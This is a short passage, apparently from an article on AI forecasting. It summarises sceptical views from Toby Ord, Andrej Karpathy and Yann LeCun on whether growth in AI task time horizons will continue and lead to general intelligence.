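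Other sceptics doubt that the trend will last, or that it leads to general intelligence at all. Toby Ord, a philosopher who has written a series on AI and compute, expects an appreciable slowdown from 2027. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy has said that human-level AI is about a decade away. Yann LeCun, who helped develop the neural networks behind modern AI, doesn't think language models are a viable path to it. A longer time horizon on software tasks wouldn't prove him wrong, because he could still expect models to fail at work that depends on understanding the physical world.
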